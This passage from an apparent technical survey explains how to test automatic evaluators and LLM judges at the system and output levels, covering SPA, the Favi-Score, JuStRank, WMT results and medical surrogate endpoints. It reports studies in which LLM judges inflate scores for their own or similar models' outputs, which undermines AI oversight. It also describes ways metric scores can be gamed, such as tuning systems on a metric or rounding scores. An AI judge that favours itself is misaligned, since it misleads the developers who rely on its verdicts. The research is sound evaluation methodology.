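| ONLINE-M | −5.43 (12) | 0.820 (15) | −4.91 | +0.53 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.57 (15) | 0.831 (12) | −4.58 | +2.00 |

XCOMET's SysDep here is 2.82, the distance from −0.82 to +2.00. The average human ratings of the best and worst systems are only 4.47 apart.

The metric ranks a worse system above a better one when the difference between their EDs favours the worse system and is larger than the true gap. ONLINE-M's true rating is 1.14 points higher than NLLB-Greedy's, but the metric overrates NLLB-Greedy by 1.47 points more than ONLINE-M, so it ranks NLLB-Greedy higher. ONLINE-A drops two places, although its own ED is almost zero, because the metric overrates two systems that are only slightly worse.

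SysDep can be high even when an evaluator has the same error rates on every system. For example, the earlier evaluator that was right 70% of the time correctly ranked a system with 80% good outputs above one with 70%. Of the outputs it passed, 90% of the better system's were good, compared with 84% of the other's. The pooled conversion would therefore predict 75.6% and 74.4% good outputs, for a SysDep of almost 9 points. The conversion pulls both predictions toward the overall average, which narrows the gap between the systems without reversing their order. This effect may account for some of XCOMET's SysDep, but it cannot account for the changes in order.

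A metric that gave every translation the same score would have a SysDep equal to the full range of the human averages, which is 4.47 on these data. BLEU was close to that, at 4.23. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to find translation errors, had the lowest value, 1.58.

The researchers also checked whether chance could explain the differences by splitting one system's ratings into random halves ten times and treating the 20 halves as separate systems. For XCOMET on the Chinese-to-English data, the SysDep between halves was at most 0.68. On the English-to-German data, which had only 460 rated segments per system, it reached 2.44, close to the 2.83 between real systems, so the evidence there is weaker.

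### Errors that favour one side

Pairwise comparisons allow a simpler measure, the share of prompts on which the evaluator agrees with people. Suppose people prefer B's answer on 520 of 1,000 prompts and A's on the other 480. An evaluator that reverses 50 of these preferences, all in A's favour, agrees with people on 95% of the prompts but ranks A above B by 530 to 470.

Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, propose to measure how one-sided such errors are. A reversed preference has a weight of 2, because it takes a win from one system and gives it to the other. Confusing a preference with a tie has a weight of 1. The weight is positive if the error favours the first system and negative if it favours the second. The Favi-Score is the average weight per error, which equals

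Favi-Score = (evaluator's margin − human margin) / number of errors

In the example, the margin is A's wins minus B's. The evaluator's margin is +60 and the human margin is −40, a difference of 100. Dividing that by the 50 errors gives a Favi-Score of 2, the highest possible. If 25 of the errors had favoured each system, the score would be 0 and B would have won by 40 under the evaluator as well.

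A Favi-Score of zero guarantees the right order because the margins are then equal, but a small nonzero score can still change the order, since the total shift also depends on the number of errors. In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator makes 480 errors in 1,000 comparisons and has a Favi-Score of only −0.104. These errors reduce the first system's lead from 300 to 250, and the same shift of 50 would have reversed a lead of 40.

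The researchers calculated the score, which measures how one-sided a metric's errors are, for metrics of chatbots, summaries and translations. Its rank correlation with the share of individual verdicts that a metric got right was −0.01, so accuracy on single comparisons was almost unrelated to how one-sided the errors were. As expected, pairs of systems that a metric put in the wrong order tended to have larger scores. On English-to-German translations, the metric COMET-22 underrated a human translation against every system, although experts placed it at the top. It also underrated a system called M2M100, but this didn't affect the ranking because experts also placed M2M100 last. Gera and colleagues' *JuStRank* measures a similar bias in LLM judges.

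### Where uneven errors come from

LLM judges tend to overrate their own outputs and those of related models, which researchers call self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested for it on tasks with checkable answers in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In one task, twelve models judged whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was the most accurate, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was 20 times as likely to miss a failed test in its own code as in an unrelated model's.

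The researchers grouped the outputs by how hard all twelve judges had found them, to check whether GPT-5 simply makes subtler mistakes than other models. GPT-5 was still 7 to 15 times as likely to miss its own failures in each of the three hardest groups.

These ratios do not show how much a model's score changes. Suppose a judge misses 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models', and every model fails 10% of the tests. The judge would then add 2 points to its own score and 0.1 to the others', which is enough to move it past close competitors but not distant ones.

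Pombal and colleagues measured how self-preference affects scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. They compared each judge with the majority vote of five LLM judges, after subtracting the judge's average leniency. GPT-5 gave its own answers 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its own 10.9. GPT-5 also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an extra 2.0 points, so its advantage over that model was 2.6. Some judges, including Llama 4 Maverick, showed no self-preference. Because the reference was a vote of language models, any preference that all five shared would not appear in these figures.

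A high score that a judge gives itself is not proof of bias, because its outputs may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two with human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models. They fitted the equation

Judge's score = a + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it comes from a related model) + error

where a covers the judge's general leniency and differences between the qualities being rated, such as helpfulness. The self-preference is γ. With β at 0.8, γ at 0.25 and a at zero, for example, a judge would give another model's answer of quality 0.5 a score of 0.40, and its own equally good answer 0.65. The results showed self-preference in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two older Claude models, and the opposite in Llama 3 8B. One weakness of this method is that the human ratings are noisy.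 The equation then corrects for only part of the difference in quality, so a judge that writes better answers can look more biased than it is.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares judges without using human ratings. For a given answer, it subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other judges. Both ranks are for the same answer, so the answer's quality cannot explain the difference. But this method assumes that the other judges are neutral.

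Judges may instead favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the true accuracies were 41% for Qwen2.5-7B and 51% for Llama 3.1 70B. The change of format may account for some of the discrepancy. Across all nine judges, however, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's received higher scores than their accuracy could explain.

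Using a different judge, or several, therefore solves only part of the problem. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a vote of five judges from different companies reduced but did not eliminate self-preference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at cases where a decision model, a cheaper kind of evaluator, was confidently wrong. LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, about twice as many as expected if their errors were independent. Disagreement among the human raters may explain some of these cases, but not those where the raters were unanimous.

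A bias toward a style can have the same effect as self-preference. If an evaluator adds 5 points to any answer with a bulleted list, a system that uses lists in 80% of its answers gains an average of 3 points over one that uses them in 20%.

Newer systems can also make an evaluator's errors more uneven across systems. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay about search systems, describes a case in which researchers confirm that a judge agrees with people about existing systems, and developers then build the judge's signal into new ones, for example to reorder search results. People often do find the new results better, but the new systems also score higher because they share the judge's errors, and the earlier test doesn't show how large that advantage is. In the essay's extreme example, the relevant documents are defined as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-ranking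 method, so BM25 gets a perfect score however poor its results are.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for an outcome such as survival because they are available sooner. The best-known failure involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system and cause extra beats, which sometimes lead to a fatal loss of rhythm. Doctors therefore expected suppressing the extra beats to save lives.

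The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs, reports that 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the placebo group's risk of dying and 3.6 times its risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had nonetheless suppressed the extra beats.

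Invented numbers show how a measurement can predict which patients will survive and still favour the wrong treatment.

| | Deaths, few extra beats | Deaths, many extra beats | Deaths, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 4 of 200 (2%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 4.4% |
| Drug | 48 of 800 (6%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 7.8% |

In both groups, patients with few extra beats are less likely to die, and the drug quadruples the number of such patients. But the drug also does harm that the number of beats doesn't reflect, so more patients die overall. Similarly, a new AI system might write more clearly but invent more facts. An evaluator that rewards clarity and misses invented facts would rank the new system higher, even if each system's clearer answers were also its more accurate ones.

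Statisticians including Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs developed the distinction between individual-level and trial-level surrogacy for such cases. At the individual level, the surrogate predicts an individual patient's final outcome. At the trial level, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome. Breast cancer is an example of the first without the second. Patients whose tumour has disappeared by the time of surgery tend to live longer, but treatments that made more tumours disappear have not brought matching gains in survival, as Buyse, Saad and colleagues explain in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022).

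A metric has the equivalent of trial-level surrogacy if the difference between two systems' average scores predicts the difference between their average expert ratings. A single trial can show how a surrogate relates to outcomes among patients, but only a combined analysis of several trials can establish trial-level surrogacy, according to *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses*. Likewise, thousands of expert labels for two systems provide only one comparison between systems. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement* reports that agencies that decide which treatments to pay for give the most weight to trial-level evidence.

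Results from one population may not apply to another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's findings from high-risk patients after a heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions. Results from testing an evaluator on one generation of systems may likewise not apply to the next.

The comparison with CAST has two limits. First, CAST's investigators could count extra beats correctly but wrongly assumed that fewer beats meant fewer deaths. An evaluator can also measure the wrong quality, but it may instead misjudge the quality it is supposed to measure. Second, extra beats are part of the process that can kill a patient, whereas an evaluator's score has no effect on an output that already exists.

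AI developers also have an advantage over medical researchers. Most medical trials give each patient only one of the treatments, and survival may take years to measure. Two AI systems can answer the same prompts, and experts can often label both answers within days. Developers can then see which outputs led the evaluator to rank the worse system higher.

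## Testing an evaluator that will rank systems

A developer tests whether an evaluator can rank systems by having it rank systems that people have already ranked. The test has five steps.

1. Choose systems that resemble the ones the evaluator will later compare.
2. Obtain a trusted ranking of them, usually from human ratings.
3. Run the evaluator on the systems' outputs and combine each system's scores into one.
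4. Measure how closely the two rankings agree, over all pairs of systems and over close pairs alone.
5. Report how much the result could change with other prompts or other systems.

Each system is one data point here, so the test needs many systems as well as many outputs.

### The systems and the trusted ranking

The systems used to test the evaluator should be about as good as the systems it will later rank, and should differ in quality by about as much. A test on models from twenty companies is weak evidence that the evaluator can rank versions of one company's model, because those versions usually differ less.

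An evaluator may also rank systems less accurately if developers used it to build some of them. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which relied on metrics alone, warned that its order might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to pick one. Lavie and colleagues measured this effect by repeating their 2025 test on only the systems unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, mostly general language models and public translation services. COMET-22's agreement with the human ranking rose from 0.709 to 0.770, on a scale explained below, while GPT-4.1's barely changed (0.849 to 0.840). The lower COMET-22 figure is the better guide for a developer who has tuned some candidates on that metric.

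Producing a trusted ranking takes a lot of human work. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the human evaluation at WMT26 took 102,060 annotation items for 48 systems. The 2025 organisers saved effort by having people rate only the half of the texts on which the translations differed most. For chatbots, researchers often borrow the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site has not published all the prompts and answers behind its votes, so researchers have to run their evaluator on other prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement between the evaluator's ranking and the site's.

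Human rankings also vary from sample to sample. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, studied two collections of news summaries, with 16 and 25 systems, in which people had judged 100 summaries from each system. Two human rankings based on different random samples of 100 documents agreed with a Kendall's tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85. Even a perfect evaluator would therefore have a tau below 1 when compared with such rankings.

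Running the evaluator on documents that people haven't judged can make its system scores less noisy. Researchers had been calculating metric scores on only the 100 documents that people had judged, although the full test set had 11,490. When Deutsch and colleagues used all of them, the variance of the systems' metric scores fell by about 99%. The confidence intervals for tau became 51% narrower on one collection and 16% narrower on the other.

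### From scores to a ranking

The mean, the median and the win rate can put the same systems in different orders, even when an evaluator scores only two systems on five prompts.

| | Scores | Mean | Median | Prompts won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80, 80, 80, 80, 0 | 64 | 80 | 4 of 5 |
| System B | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 | 1 of 5 |

B has the higher mean, while A has the higher median and the higher win rate. The mean is the better choice if one terrible answer in five should count heavily. The trusted ranking should use the same definition of quality as the method the developer picks. Chatbot Arena's ranking, for example, counts wins regardless of margin.

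The Bradley-Terry model also works from wins. It gives each system a strength θ and assumes that

Chance that system i beats system j = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. This helps when some systems have never been compared directly. If C beats D in 75% of comparisons and D beats E in 75%, the odds are 3 to 1 each time, so the model predicts odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for C against E. The model also adjusts for some systems having been compared with weaker ones. It adds little when every pair of systems is compared on the same prompts. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found that in this case it gave mostly the same rankings as the win rate.

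In Gera and colleagues' study of LLM judges, the model and the way it was asked for a verdict had large effects, while the aggregation method had no significant effect on average. But the aggregation method can matter a great deal for a particular evaluator. Gao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B score answers one at a time on AlpacaEval, a common benchmark. The resulting ranking had a Spearman's rho of 0.56 with Chatbot Arena's when they used the mean and 0.88 when they used Bradley-Terry. They attribute the gap to such models giving nearly every answer the same score, so that small differences between answers to the same prompt get lost in an average over all prompts. On a second benchmark, Arena Hard, the mean worked better for the smaller model Mixtral 8x7B, with 0.67 against 0.27 for Bradley-Terry. Developers should therefore test an evaluator with the aggregation method they plan to use.

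Pairwise comparison requires more judgments than scoring single answers. Comparing 18 systems with one another on 500 prompts, in both orders, takes 500 × 18 × 17, or 153,000 judgments, while scoring each answer once takes 9,000. Comparing every system with a single reference system reduces the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that this worked about as well for most strong evaluators, though stronger reference systems tended to produce worse rankings. They also found that, for a fixed number of judgments, using more prompts worked better than making more comparisons per prompt.

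### Measuring agreement between rankings

The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the evaluator orders the same way people do. Without ties, it equals (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.83 means that about 91% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0 means that half are.

Pairwise accuracy treats a pair that people can barely tell apart like a pair with an obvious winner. Brian Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) in 2024 to correct this. It compares how certain the human ratings and the evaluator's scores are about each pair. The measure of certainty is a p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large for the first system if the two were in fact equally good. For one pair,

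Score = 1 − |p(human) − p(evaluator)|

and SPA is the average over all pairs. A small invented example has two systems, A and B, and five segments.

| A's score minus B's | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 10 | 20 | 5 | −5 | 15 | 45 |
| Evaluator | 4 | −6 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

If the systems were equally good, each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. Five differences allow 32 combinations of signs. For the human ratings, 3 of the 32 give a sum of 45 or more, so p is 3/32, or 0.094. For the evaluator, 15 of the 32 give a sum of 2 or more, so p is 0.469. The pair's score is 1 − |0.094 − 0.469|, or 0.625. Pairwise accuracy would give this pair a score of 1, because the evaluator and the human ratings both put A first.

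Reversing the signs of all five of the evaluator's differences gives B a lead of 2. Pairwise accuracy drops from 1 to 0, although the evaluator has only moved from a tiny lead for A to a tiny lead for B. The evaluator's p-value becomes 20/32, and the soft score falls from 0.625 to 0.469. Real tests have hundreds of segments, so a program draws a random sample of the sign combinations, typically 1,000.

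*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) names SPA as the official system-level measure of WMT24, and the organisers have kept it since. The 2026 metrics task for speech translation also uses it, according to *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026). Lavie and colleagues tried SPA and pairwise accuracy on the 2025 data and got almost the same scores, but SPA sorted the evaluators into 20 statistically distinct groups, while pairwise accuracy produced only 10.

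SPA has drawbacks. It rewards an evaluator for being as uncertain as people are, even if people are uncertain only because they rated few outputs. If the human p-value is 0.20 and the evaluator's is 0.001, the evaluator loses about 0.2 points for a confident and possibly correct judgment. WMT's calculation also averages segment scores, but BLEU does not compute a system's score that way. Finally, SPA values can make an evaluator look better than it is. In 2025 a baseline called SENTINEL-SRC, which scores the source text without using the translation, reached 0.509, so an SPA of 0.7 is less than halfway from a useless evaluator to a perfect one.

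Another way to judge metrics is to rank them by how much human annotation they save when researchers use both to compare systems, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proposes.

### Why a wide spread of systems flatters an evaluator

One very bad system can make a useless evaluator look excellent, as these invented averages illustrate.

| System | Human average | Evaluator's average |
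|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 61 |
| 2 | 71 | 63 |
| 3 | 72 | 60 |
| 4 | 73 | 62 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 0 over the first four systems and 0.99 when the fifth is included. Rank measures are less sensitive, but tau still rises from 0 to 0.4. The evaluator has only distinguished system 5, which is much worse, from the rest. Nitika Mathur and colleagues demonstrated this problem in translation data in 2020 and recommended removing outliers before testing a metric.

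Removing outliers doesn't help if the remaining systems are spread over a wide range, because most pairs are still easy to rank. Deutsch and colleagues pointed out that the summarisation systems in their data fell into clusters about 5 ROUGE points apart, while new systems in published papers improved on earlier ones by only 0.5 points on average. They therefore proposed calculating tau only on pairs whose metric scores are close.

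| Metric and data | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 (closest 20% of pairs) |
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 (gap up to 0.5 points) |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 (gap up to 0.5 points) |

When the gap between two systems was the size that researchers usually reported as progress, ROUGE-1 matched human judgments about as often as chance would. These estimates are rough because the closest 20% of SummEval's 120 pairs, drawn from 16 systems, is only 24 pairs, and the human ratings may not be enough to show which system in such a pair is better. Deutsch and colleagues called for more human judgments, focused on similar systems.

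Studies have defined a close pair of systems in two ways. Deutsch and colleagues used the gap in the evaluator's scores, which is what a developer sees when deciding whether to believe an improvement. Gao and colleagues used the gap in human ratings, to test whether an evaluator can detect a real difference of a given size. They also left out pairs whose confidence intervals in Chatbot Arena overlapped, so that noise in the human ranking would not count against the evaluator.

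Lavie and colleagues applied the first approach to 14 language pairs from 2025 to produce a table of minimum gaps. The middle column gives the gap at which a significance test on the evaluator's own scores had an 80% chance of finding a difference. The last column gives the gap at which human ratings had an 80% chance of significantly favouring the same system.

| Evaluator | Gap for its own scores | Gap for human ratings |
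|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| TASER-Ref | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

TASER-Ref prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to assess a translation. The three evaluators use different scales, so the sizes of their gaps do not show which is best. For each evaluator, the gap that predicts a difference in human ratings is three to four times as large as the gap needed for statistical significance. A BLEU improvement of 1 point is usually statistically significant but poor evidence that people would see an improvement. Scoring more outputs would shrink the gap needed for significance but not remove the evaluator's bias toward one of the systems. The organisers warn against using these gaps as cut-offs in place of a significance test or a human evaluation.

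### How certain the result is

An agreement score needs a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples the prompts at random with replacement, recalculates both rankings and their agreement each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, this interval originally ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could have been anything from useless to very good.

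Resampling prompts doesn't show how well the evaluator would rank other systems. If the evaluator will judge future systems, the program should resample the systems as well. The number of systems limits what any test can establish. Random orderings of ten systems produce taus with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a tau of 0.4 could easily be luck. With 60 systems, the standard deviation is 0.09.

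The best way to compare two evaluators is to test the difference between them on the same samples, because the same hard prompts then affect both. Trying many evaluators and reporting only the best one exaggerates its quality, since the top scorer was probably lucky. Testing it on a new set of systems or prompts gives a fairer estimate.

### JuStRank: 48 judges and 63 systems

Gera and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on LLM judges and reward models. They had 48 judges score the answers of 63 systems to the 500 difficult prompts of Arena Hard, which produced 1.5 million scores. Eight judges were reward models. The other 40 were ten language models, each prompted in four ways: for a score from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", for a yes-or-no answer on whether the response is good (with the probability of "yes" as the score), and for a comparison with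 an older GPT-4 model's answer. The trusted ranking came from about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes on hard English prompts and covered 59 of the systems.

Qwen2.5-72B, using the five labels and the win rate, produced the ranking closest to the human one, with a tau of 0.827. If there were no ties, about 148 of the 1,711 pairs of systems were in the wrong order. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, came second at 0.823. The difference is three or four pairs, so the test gives no good reason to prefer the larger model.

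The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered almost as much as their choice of judge model. This table shows some of the results with Bradley-Terry aggregation.

| Judge | Form of verdict | Tau | Decisiveness (α) | Bias (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | reward score | 0.819 | 1.84 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | five labels | 0.817 | 4.76 | 0.079 |
| Mistral Large | five labels | 0.811 | 5.47 | 0.086 |
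| Llama 3.1 8B | probability of "yes" | 0.741 | 0.60 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | comparison | 0.730 | 3.58 | 0.112 |
| Mistral Large | probability of "yes" | 0.369 | 1.17 | 0.123 |

The researchers use "decisiveness" to mean how much a judge exaggerates the gap between two systems. For example, when people prefer the stronger system on 80% of prompts, Llama 3.1 405B tends to prefer it on more than 90%. The researchers measured decisiveness by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts human win rates into the judge's. The curve is the cumulative beta distribution with both parameters equal to α. At α = 1, the judge's win rates equal the human ones. At α = 2, the curve is 3x² − 2x³, which turns a human win rate of 80% into 90%.

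Across the 48 judges, α correlated with tau at 0.55, so more decisive judges tended to rank systems better. Wider gaps between win rates make it easier to identify the better system from few outputs. But part of the correlation is probably automatic, because a judge whose scores are mostly noise has win rates near 50%, which lowers both α and tau. The researchers could not determine why some judges are so decisive. The judges may recognise strong systems by their style, or the human win rates may be less extreme because voters disagree with one another.

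Gera and colleagues compared each system's win rate against each opponent according to a judge with its win rate according to people. After allowing for decisiveness, they subtracted the human win rate from the judge's and averaged the differences to get the judge's bias toward that system. A judge's overall bias, δ, is the standard deviation of these averages across systems. This overall bias had a correlation of −0.56 with tau and almost none (−0.07) with decisiveness. Many judges shared the same biases, so averaging their verdicts would not remove these biases. Most judges strongly overrated Athene-70B, often placing it first, while GPT-4-0613, which people ranked 27th, had a median rank of 38 among the judges.

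Low bias did not guarantee a good ranking. Llama 3.1 8B had a lower δ than any judge above it in the table, but it was so indecisive that several judges with more bias ranked the systems better. A judge also did not need accurate win rates to rank the systems well. The squared error of a judge's win rates had a correlation of only −0.19 with tau under Bradley-Terry aggregation, because many of the errors made the correct winner look even stronger. A developer who needs to know how much better one system is than another would therefore have to test that separately.

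Gera and colleagues also compared their results with RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often an evaluator picks the better of two responses. Evaluators that scored better on RewardBench did not always rank systems better. The comparison does not show why, because the two tests used different responses and slightly different prompts for the LLM judges, and the makers of some reward models may have tuned them to do well on RewardBench.

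### Gao and colleagues: close systems and a test with the data held constant

Gao and colleagues tested 12 language models as evaluators of 18 well-known chatbots. With all pairs included, the best evaluators did very well. GPT-4o reached a Spearman's rho of 0.96 on Arena Hard when it scored answers one at a time and the researchers averaged the scores.

Performance fell sharply on close pairs for almost every evaluator. On the AlpacaEval prompts, GPT-4o's tau dropped by about 0.25 when the researchers kept only pairs of systems whose Chatbot Arena ratings differed by up to about 40 points. A 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of votes. Developers choosing between versions of a model often face differences this small, so an overall correlation above 0.9 is weak evidence that an evaluator can guide that choice. The 18 systems form only 153 pairs, and the estimates for the closest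 ones are based on a handful of them.

The researchers then asked whether a developer could pick an evaluator for ranking systems by its accuracy on individual outputs. They ranked the 12 evaluators in three ways:

| Setting | Data | What makes an evaluator good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AlpacaEval or Arena Hard | Its ranking of systems matches Chatbot Arena's |
| 2 | AlpacaFarm, MT-Bench or LLMBar | It picks the response that people preferred |
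| 3 | AlpacaFarm | Its ranking of systems matches the one from people's preferences in the same data |

The design depends on AlpacaFarm, which contains human preferences between responses from 22 identified systems. The researchers could therefore use the same responses and human judgments in settings 2 and 3, changing only whether they aggregated the preferences into a ranking of systems.

The order of the evaluators in setting 3 closely resembled their order in setting 1, despite different prompts and systems. It differed substantially from their order in setting 2, even though settings 2 and 3 used the same data. This is better evidence than the RewardBench comparison that accuracy on single outputs is an unreliable guide to ranking ability, because different data cannot explain the result. But it covers only 12 evaluators, several of them weak, and with so few, a few changes of place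 can alter a rank correlation considerably.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a judge should score outputs one at a time or compare them. Gera and colleagues got better rankings from single scores, while Gao and colleagues found comparisons much better for weaker models and about equal for strong ones. The formats they used may explain the difference. Gera and colleagues' comparisons offered five answers, from "significantly better" to "significantly worse", and Gao and colleagues found that five options generally worked less well than two. Gao and colleagues calculated single scores from token probabilities, and the judges that relied on token probabilities had the lowest average tau in Gera and colleagues' study.

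Both studies used language models from 2024 or earlier as judges. Newer models have replaced them, so the exact scores are of little use for choosing a judge today. The translation workshops offer more recent figures.

### Results from WMT25 and WMT26

In 2025 Lavie and colleagues tested 48 evaluators. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with a human translation available. The segment column shows how closely evaluators agreed with people about translations of the same text.

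| Evaluator | Systems (SPA) | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| SENTINEL-SRC | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Claude 4 was among the best at ranking systems and among the worst on segments, as one would expect from an evaluator whose errors are large but fairly even across systems. TASER-Ref did well on both, so developers do not always have to choose between them.

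*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, by Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, describes how Google built MetricX-25 by training the open model Gemma 3 on public human ratings of translations. MetricX-25 beat GPT-4.1 on segments but was far behind on systems. The same happened on the two language pairs without a human translation, where MetricX-25 scored 0.514 to GPT-4.1's 0.496 on segments, and 0.583 to 0.725 on systems. Systems tuned on metrics account for some of the gap on systems. Without them, MetricX-25's SPA on the 14 language pairs rose to 0.756, and GPT-4.1's lead fell from 0.138 to 0.084.

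Scores were higher in 2026. *Hy-MT3* reports that the best evaluator at WMT26 had an SPA of 0.924, that the Hunyuan team's own LLM judge reached 0.920, and that LLM judges clearly outperformed older metrics such as COMET-22 and XCOMET. The rise from 0.849 does not measure one year's progress, because the two averages cover different languages. The 2025 average covers 14 language pairs, and the 2026 average covers the eight priority directions among WMT26's 21 language pairs. SPA scores are only comparable when they come from the same systems, texts and human ratings, so a developer who wants to compare a new judge with an old metric has to run both in the same test.

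## Testing an evaluator that will judge individual outputs

Researchers use "instance-level correlation" for several different quantities, and an evaluator can do well on one of them and badly on another.

### Pooled, per-prompt and per-system correlation

Suppose an evaluator and an expert both score the answers of three systems to three prompts. The numbers are invented.

| | A, evaluator | A, expert | B, evaluator | B, expert | C, evaluator | C, expert |
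|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Prompt 2 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Prompt 3 | 70 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 70 |

The pooled correlation, calculated over all nine outputs, is 0.80. The per-prompt correlation is −1 because on every prompt the expert prefers A to B and B to C, while the evaluator ranks them in the opposite order. The per-system correlation is +1 because the expert and the evaluator both rate each system worst on prompt 1 and best on prompt 3. With less regular data, one would average the correlations across prompts or across systems.

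| Correlation | Question it answers | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Does a higher score mean a better output, whatever the prompt and system? | 0.80 |
| Per prompt | Which answer to this prompt is better? | −1 |
| Per system | On which prompts did this system do badly? | +1 |

A developer could use this evaluator to pick out a system's weakest outputs for human review, but not to choose between answers to the same prompt. The developer couldn't tell this from the pooled figure, which is high because the prompts differ much more than the systems do. The earlier split into variation between and within systems also works for prompts.

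Papers use similar names for different groupings. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) calls the per-prompt version "group-by-item", while *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses "item level" for the per-system version. A reader who finds an "item-level correlation" in a paper therefore has to check the formula to see which grouping it uses. The translation workshop has mostly used the per-prompt version, but it used the pooled one in 2021 and all three in 2022.

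An evaluator can even get a respectable pooled correlation without using the output. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared 26 metrics on English-to-German translations from 2024. One was a version of SENTINEL-SRC, the baseline that scores only the source text and so gives every translation of it the same score. Its pooled correlation with expert ratings was 0.262, ranking 13th, ahead of BERTScore (0.201) and BLEU (0.149). It had learned something about which texts are hard to translate. Its per-prompt score was 0, tied for last.

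### Equal scores

Ties complicate per-prompt comparisons. Experts who count translation errors often give two translations the same score, most often because neither contains an error. In the English-to-German data from 2022, experts gave equal scores to 53% of pairs of translations of the same text. Metrics differ greatly in how often they produce ties. COMET-22 gave equal scores to 1.3% of these pairs, while MaTESe, which predicts the errors an expert would mark, gave equal scores to 72%.

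Kendall's tau gives an evaluator no credit for recognising that two outputs are equally good. The first two evaluators in this table come from Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, and the third is added here. The expert counted 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 errors in six translations, which form 15 pairs.

| Evaluator | Its error scores | Tau | Pairs right | Pairs right after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.47 | 14 | 14 |
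| Q | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.60 | 9 | 10 |
| R | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.60 | 9 | 15 |

P makes one mistake, swapping the last two translations. Q makes six by giving the four perfect translations different scores, yet its tau is higher. Some variants of tau leave out every pair that the expert tied, and these give Q the maximum score of 1.

Other variants let an evaluator raise its result by giving equal scores on difficult prompts. If it gives all answers to a prompt the same score, the correlation for that prompt is undefined, and the usual software drops the prompt from the average. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag deliberately exploited this by rounding the scores of a metric called Metric-X into a few broad bands, and its measured correlation rose by a large margin.

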